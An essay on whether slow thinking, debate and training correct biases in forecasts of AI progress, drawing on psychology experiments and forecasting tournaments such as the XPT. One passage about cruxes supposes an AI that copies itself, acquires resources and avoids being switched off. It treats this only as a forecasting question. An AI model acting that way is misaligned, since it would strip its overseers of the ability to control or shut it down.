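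To test for real acceleration, researchers need to know what a careful person could have predicted from the data available at the time. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in AI capabilities from the start of September 2024, just before a new kind of model sped up progress. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, and found that the trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Real acceleration may therefore excuse a forecast for 2025 that was slightly too low, but probably not one that was far too low. The comparison can't show whether the forecast of 2054 for mathematics was unreasonable, because AI had not yet solved a major open problem in 2024, so there was no trend to extend.

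## Does thinking more slowly remove such biases in experiments?

Thinking for longer might help forecasters catch some errors, such as treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. Psychologists have tested slower thinking in many experiments, but apparently never on AI forecasts. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and most problems had a known right answer. The results can therefore show how well deliberation corrects intuition in general, but applying them to AI experts is an inference.

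People tend to favour deliberation even when it performs no better than intuition. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, participants read descriptions of intuitive and deliberate reasoners and rated the deliberate ones higher. In one version, the descriptions gave both kinds of reasoner the same score on a reasoning test, such as 95%, and participants still preferred deliberation.

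### A missing comparison

Suppose that people told to answer quickly get 50% of problems right and people told to think slowly get 60%. The difference could arise because slow thinking improved answers or because hurrying made them worse. If people working at their own pace would also have scored 60%, hurrying caused the whole difference. Researchers need a third group, working at its own pace, to find out which explanation is right.

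Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, found that earlier experiments on decision speed had compared a fast group with either a slow group or a control group. They knew of none that compared a slow group with a control group, though some studies had found that telling people to "think logically" helped with logic problems. The missing comparison matters because advice to slow down is meant for people working at their own pace, as a control group does.

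A similar flaw once made *unconscious* thought look better than conscious thought. In those experiments, the people assigned to think consciously had to spend an unnaturally long time on their decisions. In 2008, Payne and colleagues added a group that could think consciously for as long as it liked, and that group did as well as the unconscious thinkers.

### Slowing 237 people down

Lawson and colleagues recruited 1,706 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. In the main part of the experiment, each person answered 12 problems, two for each of six well-known biases:

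- conjunction fallacy: ranking "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller"
- base-rate neglect: paying too little attention to how common something is
- denominator neglect: preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10, because nine is more than one
- probability matching: guessing the likelier colour only most of the time, when guessing it every time would win more often
- default bias: preferring to do nothing even when acting is safer
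- Cell A bias: judging a treatment mainly by the patients who took it and recovered, and neglecting everyone else

The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions. The control group could take as long as it liked. The fast group had to give the first answer that came to mind, and the slow group had to reflect deeply before answering. People in the incentive group could win 50 cents if they got one randomly chosen question right. The combined group gave a quick answer to each problem and then a considered one.

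| Condition | People | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Incentive | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Slow | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Combined, quick answer | 235 | | 50.7% |
| Combined, considered answer | 235 | | 59.1% |

Hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while slowing down raised it by 2.7, or about one extra right answer in every 37. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10 points for the drop from hurrying. For slowing down, the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6, so the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

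The researchers' own statistical models gave similar results. The benefit of slowing down was significant only when they adjusted for several tests of reflection and numeracy at once, and then only barely (p = 0.049). The slow group also happened to know slightly more about statistics. After the researchers adjusted for that, the benefit shrank and was no longer significant. Payment made about as little difference as slow thinking.

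Hurrying still appeared to hurt more than slowing down helped when Lawson and colleagues left out people whose response times or own reports suggested that they hadn't followed instructions. This check addresses the possible objection that people obey an instruction to hurry more readily than one to reflect, since hurrying is less work. But the slow group spent only about eight seconds longer on each problem than the control group, so the experiment can't show whether spending a week on a forecast helps an expert.

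### Knowing the rule

Kahneman wrote in 2000 that System 2 can't correct a wrong intuition if the person doesn't know the relevant rule or nothing in the problem brings it to mind. Lawson and colleagues tested this by giving people easier versions of the problems at least a day before the main part of the study. In one, people ranked how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that it had Bluetooth speakers *and* was green. Nothing about Sally suggests a stereotype, so anyone who knows the rule behind the Linda problem should rank the combination last.

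People who did well on the easy versions also tended to do well on the hard ones. In the control group, people who had answered both easy questions about a rule correctly got 68.5% of the matching hard problems right, compared with 26.5% for people who had missed both. That 42-point gap is far larger than the effect of any instruction.

Some of the gap probably reflects general ability, because people who know one statistical rule tend to know others. When the researchers used easy questions about one rule to predict success on problems that needed a different rule, the gap was 30.7 points. Knowing the right rule therefore seems to matter beyond general knowledge of statistics, though the researchers did not randomly assign who knew it.

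The slow group's advantage over the control group was about the same whether or not people knew the rule for a problem. If slow thinking works by giving people time to apply rules, it should have helped more when they knew the rule. Hurrying may have hurt people more when they knew the rule, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). Perhaps people who know a rule, and notice that it applies, already use it when they work at their own pace.

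Natural differences between people fit Kahneman's account better. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. Average accuracy on the 12 problems rose from 42.0% among people who got none of the CRT puzzles right to 70.4% among people who got all three, and people with higher CRT scores gained more from knowing the relevant rule. Each extra point on the CRT went with an increase in accuracy of 9.5 percentage points, about the same as the difference between the fast and slow groups. But psychologists still dispute whether the CRT measures a habit of reflection or mostly mathematical ability, which an instruction to slow down can't supply.

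Very large payments also had a limited effect. In a 2020 study described by Lawson and colleagues, Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi about a month's salary for right answers. The participants took substantially longer, but their performance barely changed on five of six tasks. The exception was the CRT, where the share of right answers rose from about 35% to 48%. The CRT's bat-and-ball puzzle needs only addition and subtraction, so most people can solve it once they try. On the other tasks, people may not have known the rule they needed, so extra effort didn't help.

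Payment may also fail because people already believe that their way of judging is appropriate. *Reducing the causal illusion*, a study of people who see a treatment as effective when it isn't, suggests this explanation after finding that paying for accuracy gave no conclusive improvement. A forecaster who extends a benchmark score in a straight line may likewise see nothing to correct, and could use extra time just to repeat the same calculation more carefully.

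### Forecasting a series of numbers

The answer to a problem like Sally's car follows from a rule, but nobody can deduce when an AI milestone will arrive. Forecasting a milestone is more like a laboratory task in which people see past values of a series, such as a product's sales, and predict the next ones.

In *Judgmental forecasting*, Moritz, Siemsen and Kremer (2014) studied how reflection and decision speed affect people's forecasts. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to make smaller errors, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Errors were larger when people decided very quickly or very slowly. *Cognitive Reflection and Forecasting* (2014), from the Carlson School, the business school where Siemsen worked, attributes the larger errors in slow decisions to overthinking.

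Overthinking isn't the only possible cause, because people may also take longer when a problem is hard or when they are confused. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a study of chess, explains that players spend more time on a move when their two best options seem nearly equal. It also found that faster decisions went with better play than its model of a player with limited thinking capacity predicted. Moritz and colleagues partly address the question of cause with evidence that changing people's speed can improve their forecasts. But their task was predicting the next value in a series, so theic results are little help in deciding how many hours to spend forecasting a date for high-level machine intelligence.

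De Baets and Vanderheyden (2021) tested both novice and expert forecasters for four specific biases:

- optimism
- adding random-looking wiggles to a forecast
- expecting a high value to follow another high value when the values are independent
- damping, which means expecting a trend to flatten out

All four biases were common. Neither cognitive reflection nor thinking style was consistently related to them, and the experts were not significantly less biased than the novices. Damping is the most relevant here because it would make forecasts of fast AI progress too low.

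De Baets (2017) reported in a poster that people damped trends that were bad news (rising losses and falling gains) but exaggerated those that were good news (rising gains and falling losses). If AI forecasters did the same, those who fear AI would expect slower progress than those who welcome it. The AI Digest respondents don't fit that pattern well, because many of them feared a very bad outcome and also expected machines to match people soon.

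Moritz and colleagues found that reflective people forecast better, but they measured the overall size of people's errors, which includes noise. De Baets and Vanderheyden looked mainly for errors in a consistent direction. Reflective people could make smaller errors because their forecasts are less noisy, without being any less biased, which would explain why the two studies' findings seem to conflict.

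*When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports an experiment on base rates in which more reflective people made smaller errors when direction was ignored. But when the researchers let errors in opposite directions cancel, the average error was −0.7 for the least reflective group, −3 for the middle group and −11.9 for the most reflective. The least reflective people were often wrong, but their errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

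This could matter for surveys of AI experts, which usually report an average or a median, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. If a panel behaved like the people in the base-rate experiment, more reflective members would give better individual answers but a worse average. Nobody has checked whether panels of AI experts behave this way, and the result may hold only for the problems the researchers chose.

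The evidence that reflective people forecast more accurately is stronger than the evidence that reflection causes their accuracy. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) looked for short tests that identify accurate forecasters. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) was among the most informative per minute of testing, but so were tests of numeracy, vocabulary and completing number series. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the CRT may partly be measuring general ability.

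In at least one forecasting experiment, reported in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, having less time seems to have reduced bubbles. This doesn't mean that an individual forecaster should rush, because bubbles depend on how traders' expectations reinforce one another. But it is another reason to doubt that more thinking is always better.

### A quick answer, then a considered one

Some researchers study what deliberation changes with the two-response method, in which people answer the same problem twice. People first give the answer that comes to mind, often under a strict deadline or while remembering something unrelated, so that they have little chance to reflect. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. If deliberation corrects mistaken intuitions, as the popular account holds, most people who end up right should start out wrong.

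But *Metareasoning*, a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, describes a CRT study in which most people who were right after reflecting had already been right under extreme time pressure or while their attention was occupied. In another study, where participants thought aloud, most of those who solved a problem gave the right answer from the start, and many who began with the tempting wrong answer kept it even after reflecting.

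Lawson and colleagues' figures show that this can't be true of every group. In a pilot, 88 people answered the bat-and-ball puzzle twice. Only 8 were right the first time and 28 were right the second time, so at least 20 of the 28 had corrected a wrong answer. On the 12 problems in the main experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 59.1%. If everyone who was right at first stayed right, about 86% of the right final answers had been right from the start. (Lucky guesses would account for some of these, because several of the problems offered only a few possible answers.)

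That 8.4-point rise shows only that deliberation made up for the rushed start. The second answers were no better than those of the control group, which answered once, at its own pace, and got 58.9% right. The two-response method needs a control group because people's improvement after reflecting would otherwise look like a clear benefit of deliberation.

Response times offer another check, because wrong answers should be faster than right ones if they come from not bothering to think. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on the CRT and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. *Thinking fast, thinking badly* (2018) found that wrong answers did come faster. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, rewrote CRT questions so that the intuitive answer was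 correct, and people then answered faster, as dual-process theory predicts. These results are compatible, since wrong answers may be somewhat faster on average even if response time is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer is right.

The two-response results suggest that, for AI forecasting, the source of a good first answer matters a great deal. A person who has solved many similar puzzles may see the solution at once, but few AI researchers have had that kind of practice with milestone dates. Their first answers may be poor because they lack feedback, which reflection alone doesn't provide.

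### What reduces anchoring?

Anchoring has proved hard to reduce. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce it in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, and it was among the biases that Enke and colleagues tested with a month's salary at stake. Lawson and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found no relationship between people's CRT scores and how strongly a number anchored them, though it linked higher scores to several other kinds of good judgement.

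In 2005, Epley and Gilovich reported that payments and warnings reduced anchoring when people had supplied the starting number themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it. If this applies to AI surveys, warning respondents about anchoring would do little to offset a current score printed in the question, such as the 55% that AI Digest first showed for SWE-Bench Verified. But the result rests on the idea that people adjust step by step from their own starting points, and later experiments have cast doubt on that idea.

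Asking people to consider the opposite has worked better. In a study published in 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer mentioned a high or low price to car experts, then asked them to value a used car. The experts' valuations moved towards the price they had heard. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters asked them to name reasons why that price might be wrong. This study is more relevant to AI researchers than most because the experts were judging something in their own field.

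Asking people for opposing reasons works differently from telling them to think harder, because it changes which facts come to mind. A person who has just heard a high price for a car tends to think of the car's good features, which make the price seem reasonable, and extra thinking can bring up more good features. An AI forecaster who starts from a benchmark score of 35% could list reasons why next year's score might be far above 50%, and then reasons why it might barely change. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves AI forecasts, and it could make them worse if the anchor was already close to the truth.

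### Training people to avoid particular biases

If people need to know a rule and recognise when it applies, teaching them might achieve more than slowing them down. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 1,748 people. They measured reflection with a second version of the CRT that needs no calculation. In one of its questions, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and people have to say what place the runner is now in. (Many say first, but the answer is second.)

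Making people wait before answering didn't detectably improve their scores, and neither did asking them to recall a time when careful thinking had served them well. A short training session on cognitive biases did improve scores, as did asking people to justify their answers. The experiment included a group that did nothing special and a group that did an unrelated task, so the gains didn't come merely from comparing trained people with hurried ones. However, the test came straight after the training and used the kind of trick questions the training warned about.

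In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues tested how long the effects of training last. Participants either played a computer game that gave practice and personal feedback, or watched an instructional video. One of the two experiments covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as we do. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

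These effects are much larger than any obtained by telling people to slow down, and they lasted. But the participants knew that the research was about bias, and the later tests resembled the earlier ones. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this in a 2019 study of 290 graduate students. Some students happened to receive the training before they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and others afterwards. The students didn't know that the case was connected to the training. Those already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the case's opening assumption.

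Training of this kind could plausibly help AI forecasters with anchoring. It is less likely to help with mistakes that come from not knowing enough about AI, such as using an outdated doubling time or overestimating how hard a new benchmark is. Teaching people to resist one particular bias could also make them overcorrect. A forecaster who learns to discount striking recent results may discount them too much, and recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low already.

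### Are there two systems at all?

The popular idea that deliberate thinking, or System 2, corrects biases depends on a theory that psychologists have been revising for years. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended a modest version of it in 2013. They gave up the claim that one kind of thinking is always fast, automatic and biased while the other is always slow, controlled and accurate, and treated these as only typical features. They defined the first kind as thinking that runs by itself and doesn't need working memory, and the second as thinking that uses working memory and lets us simulate situations that differ from the one we believe we are in. Working memory is the small store in which we hold things while thinking about them.

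On this view, taking longer isn't the same as deliberating, since someone could spend an extra eight seconds rereading a question without simulating anything. The small effect of Lawson and colleagues' instruction therefore doesn't refute Evans and Stanovich, whose account suggests a more specific exercise. A forecaster would imagine that a milestone has arrived two years early, or five years late, and ask what must have happened. However, this defence makes the theory harder to test, because neither speed nor accuracy would then show which kind of thinking took place.

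Wim De Neys has proposed a larger revision, in which intuition can produce several answers at once, including the logically correct one if a person has practised the relevant rule enough. People then deliberate when two intuitions of similar strength conflict, often to choose between them rather than to work out a new answer. This fits the finding that many people who end up with the right answer had it immediately. It also implies that deliberation may never begin if only one answer comes to mind. An AI researcher who feels sure that a benchmark is years from being solved would feel no conflict and so have no prompt to check.

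David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a more radical objection in 2018, arguing that the features supposed to define the two systems don't reliably occur together. A mental process can be conscious or unconscious, intentional or unintentional, controllable or uncontrollable, and efficient or effortful. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and a two-type theory is right only if most thinking falls into two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh found no good evidence that it does. An experienced driver, for example, steers intentionally and can stop at will, but with little effort or awareness. If they are right, nobody can follow the instruction to "use System 2", because the term doesn't refer to a single process. Researchers would then do better to test which particular procedures work.

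Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive* *process model*, tested whether deliberation involves a different process or just more careful use of the same one. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times. Each time, people saw predictions from four experts, along with how often each expert had been right before. In one case, an expert who was right 87% of the time favoured stock A, two experts who were right 76% and 60% of the time favoured stock B, and the fourth rated both stocks the same. Counting experts favours B. But the proper weight for each expert is the log-odds of being right, and that favours A:

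A: ln(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 1.90

B: ln(0.76 ÷ 0.24) + ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 1.15 + 0.41 = 1.56

People told to decide intuitively took 5.6 seconds on average and made the better choice 87% of the time. Those told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds and made it 91% of the time. Forst and Glöckner used people's choices, response times and confidence to test whether deliberation made more of them switch to step-by-step rules, and found no significant difference between the groups. Most people in both groups best fit a model in which all the evidence interacts at once until one option wins. For instance, people decided faster when the experts agreed, although adding up four opinions one by one should take as long either way.

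*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with different CRT scores. Even the lowest scorers' choices matched the same model 84% of the time, and the match improved as scores rose.

On this account, deliberation improves decisions by helping people make better use of the evidence in front of them. In the stock task, that evidence was complete, and the screen showed exactly how far to trust each expert. AI forecasters have to find their own evidence and guess how reliable it is, so careful weighing may help them less. The 4-point gain may also overstate the benefit of deliberation. Forst and Glöckner had no group that worked at its own pace, so some or all of the difference may have arisen because hurrying made decisions worse.

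## Has deliberation corrected the forecasts of people who study AI?

People in laboratory experiments on slow thinking often spent less than a minute on each problem, whereas someone who forecasts AI seriously can spend weeks, look things up and argue with people who disagree. The closest thing to a field test of this longer deliberation is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants debated their forecasts for several months. They still gave low probabilities to the results AI later achieved, so we can use the tournament to examine what long deliberation does to forecasts that are too low.

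### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to make people argue. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person made private forecasts.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
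3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to answer each other's arguments, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote about five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Everyone forecast the long-term risks, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term events, some about AI progress.

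The organisers could reward accuracy on the nearer questions once they resolved. For questions about 2100, that would take too long, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain this method, which they call reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Two teams of top forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast, and both get feedback within days. With the right ground rules, they argue, a forecaster's best strategy is still to look for the true answer, because other careful people will be doing the same.

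But this method could discourage people from correcting a shared error, because a forecaster who thinks everyone else is making the same mistake will score better by predicting the mistake than by correcting it. Karger and colleagues themselves recommend treating such scores warily unless they turn out to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes.

### What months of discussion changed

Karger concluded that persuasion was "largely a wash". AI experts and superforecasters barely converged on the nearer questions. Their forecasts moved more on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts lowered theirs from 6% in their private forecasts to 3% at the end, and superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%.

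The gap between the groups roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds, which treat small probabilities more evenly. It narrowed only because the experts moved toward the superforecasters, who themselves moved away from the experts. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, but Karger notes that the experts may instead have been reacting to news, since people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time.

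He also read many of the arguments as they happened. In some, an expert cited the risk estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. These arguments made no progress. In others, someone changed a forecast after a teammate pointed out a key fact they had forgotten. Discussion could evidently correct an oversight, but it did much less when people disagreed about what counted as evidence.

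Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they had little reason to fear being proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding could also occur without bias. Karger says in the interview that the beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people with very different views of 2100 can sincerely agree about the next two years.

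### A premise that survived the discussion

At the end of the XPT, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI did so in July 2025. Participants had been warned that progress in mathematics might be fast, because Google's surprisingly high score on the MATH benchmark came out in the tournament's first month. If they had overreacted to that result, their mathematics forecasts should have been too optimistic.

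One participant's account suggests why they weren't. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He says someone who followed AI through news headlines could easily see 75 years of exaggerated promises. McCluskey thought AI was underhyped, but he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed, so he was unprepared to explain his view.

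McCluskey's main success was with a person who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected this person had similar doubts that never came up.

On some questions, the groups had little to argue about. The tournament's report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found little or no difference between their forecasts of 2030 scores on three AI benchmarks. Debate brings out errors that only one side can see, so if everyone on a team expects similar scores, nobody has much reason to challenge the forecasts, even if they are too low.

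The Forecasting Research Institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them hadn't changed their minds then either. This seems to have been an informal check.

In the XPT, skilled people deliberated for months with money at stake and still made large errors in one direction. This doesn't show that deliberation failed, because the tournament had no comparison group that forecast without deliberating. Without the discussions, the AI forecasts might have been even lower.

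The organisers could check whether forecasts improved by comparing the accuracy of participants' private first-stage forecasts and their final ones on the questions that now have answers. But participants also read the news between June and October, so the discussions might not have caused any improvement. A proper test would randomly assign some participants to spend the same months without discussion and then forecast again.

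### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

McCluskey complained that the tournament spread people's efforts over 59 questions, and wanted to focus on the few that mattered most. Other critics doubted that the two sides had understood each other. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive exchange, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

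The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

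The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that might change someone's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

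Their estimates moved about as little as those in the XPT:

| Exercise and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| XPT (extinction), AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| XPT (extinction), superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| 2023 exchange (existential catastrophe), concerned | 25% | 20% |
| 2023 exchange (existential catastrophe), sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence, in this case on how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

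Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to give the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched what the other side had written. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and it may take longer than eight weeks to understand an unfamiliar view as its holders do. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after a thousand hours.

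The cruxes were also weak. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that a real demonstration would affect their estimates. Their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found such an AI, but they thought the chance of testers finding one was only about 1%.

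Some of this stability comes from the arithmetic of probability rather than from stubbornness. To be consistent, a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%.

The two sides agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

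Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to each side's starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group thought about what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Eight weeks of argument made these assumptions clearer, but neither side abandoned its own.

Nobody yet knows which side is closer to the truth. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, and less committed forecasters might be easier to persuade. Even if the two sides had agreed, their shared estimate could have been wrong.

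Researchers in other fields have been somewhat more willing to change their minds when they tested a disagreement together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several credited the data from their joint studies. The participants in the AI exchange had no such data, and most of their disagreement concerned events decades or centuries away.

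### Forecasters who say they corrected themselves

Shorter-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and some forecasters say they have learned from the results. Todd, for example, says his forecasts have improved since late 2025, when he stopped choosing a value midway between two trends and stopped misreading small rises in very low benchmark scores.

Todd's explanation is specific, and someone could check it by comparing his forecasts before and after the change, but it is weak evidence that deliberation corrects forecasts. He examined his method in a period when AI kept beating his forecasts, so he had feedback as well as time to reflect. He also made few formal forecasts. By his count, three of the forecasts he has been able to judge fell within his ranges, and two were much too low.

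Almost any change that raised his numbers would have made them more accurate, because AI progressed so quickly in this period. Doubling his FrontierMath forecast from 32% to 64%, which requires no understanding of trends or percentages, would have brought it much closer to the 94% that AI reached. We would need to see how the new method did in a period when progress was slower than people expected to know whether he had corrected his reasoning or just become more optimistic.

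There is probably a selection effect too. A forecaster who does better after changing method has a good story to publish, while one who does worse may never mention the change or may not connect it to the worse forecasts.

Steinhardt's experience with the Hypermind contest is better evidence because, after seeing how badly the crowd had missed in 2022, he published his forecasts for 2023 in advance, and they were fairly accurate. Hypermind's forecasters could learn from the same miss, but the following year they did well on MATH and not on MMLU. Experience seems to have helped, though unevenly, and two benchmarks are too few to say why. To separate the effects of reflection and feedback, researchers could show all forecasters their past results and ask a random half to work out what had gone wrong before they forecast again.

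### Training and teams in geopolitical tournaments

Researchers have run randomised experiments of this general kind on forecasts of world events. In the geopolitical tournaments that first identified superforecasters, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as election outcomes and conflicts. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training and some to work in teams, while others did neither. The groups faced the same questions and the same news, so these experiments had the comparison that the XPT lacked.

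*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The training warned people about cognitive biases and taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates when they had them. Team members could share information and question each other's reasons. The researchers also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

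In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the effects of training over four years. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. People who practised more were also more accurate, but volunteers largely chose how much to forecast, so the keener ones may have been better anyway.

That is an impressive return on an hour's work, but it is small next to the biggest errors about AI. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold by 2025. Since it happened, their Brier score on that question was

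(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

A 10% improvement would bring this score to about 0.86, the score for a forecast of 7%. The training gains are averages over many questions, so they don't predict the gain on this one, but this calculation gives a sense of scale.

It's also unclear whether the same training would make AI forecasts less biased. A forecaster who learns to ask how often similar events have happened still has to decide which events are similar. Some superforecasters in the XPT compared recent AI progress with earlier waves of AI hype, and others compared AI with technologies such as the internet, whose effect on economic growth had fallen short of predictions. The training encourages reasonable comparisons like these, but they pointed towards forecasts that turned out too low.

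### Less noise around the same date

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää and colleagues, 2021) separates three ways forecasts can become more accurate: less bias, more information and less noise. Its model treats each event as depending on many signals. Forecasters pick up some signals that bear on the event, which is information, and some that don't, which is noise. They may also lean consistently towards saying that events will or won't happen, which is bias.

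Information, the least familiar of the three, is how well forecasts distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose 30% of the events in a tournament occur, and one forecaster gives every event a 30% chance. This forecaster has no overall bias and no noise, but also no information.

The researchers can estimate bias, information and noise by comparing many people's forecasts with many outcomes. Probabilities that are too high or too low on average indicate bias. Variation that follows the outcomes indicates information, and variation unrelated to them indicates noise. When they applied the model to the geopolitical tournaments, they found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all reduced noise, and that reducing noise generally contributed more to the gains in accuracy than reducing bias. This was surprising because the training had taught people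 about biases.

Nobody appears to have applied the model to forecasts of AI milestones, but noise may have mattered in the XPT too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts helps this much only if individuals' errors partly cancel. On the AI questions, however, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, as we would expect if they shared a bias.

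An invented example shows why reducing noise might help less with AI than with geopolitics. Two panels each forecast the year of a milestone. The first shares a mistaken premise and is ten years late on average, while the second is only one year late. In both, individual forecasts have a standard deviation of six years, which discussion reduces to three. The mean squared errors (bias² + variance) are:

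| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years late on average | 100 + 36 = 136 | 100 + 9 = 109 | 20% |
| One year late on average | 1 + 36 = 37 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 73% |

The same discussion removes most of the second panel's error but only a fifth of the first's, and neither panel's average date changes. Real training and teamwork may also reduce some biases, but the geopolitical results are averages over hundreds of questions on different subjects, so they are weak evidence about whether people would give up one shared belief about AI.

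Deliberation may therefore make AI forecasts steadier without correcting a wrong premise that the forecasters share. If the first panel believes that recent AI progress is mostly hype, its members could deliberate carefully, correct one another's slips and end up with much closer forecasts. A policymaker who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have more confidence in a date that was still ten years too late.

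## Which procedures correct a forecast better than reflection alone?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, after months of deliberation, individual superforecasters and experts in the XPT were no more accurate on the first 38 resolved questions than a no-change rule, which repeats the current value, or a trend rule, which continues the recent rate of change. The median participant was still much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations lower, at about the 3rd percentile.

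Combining the participants' forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile on a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

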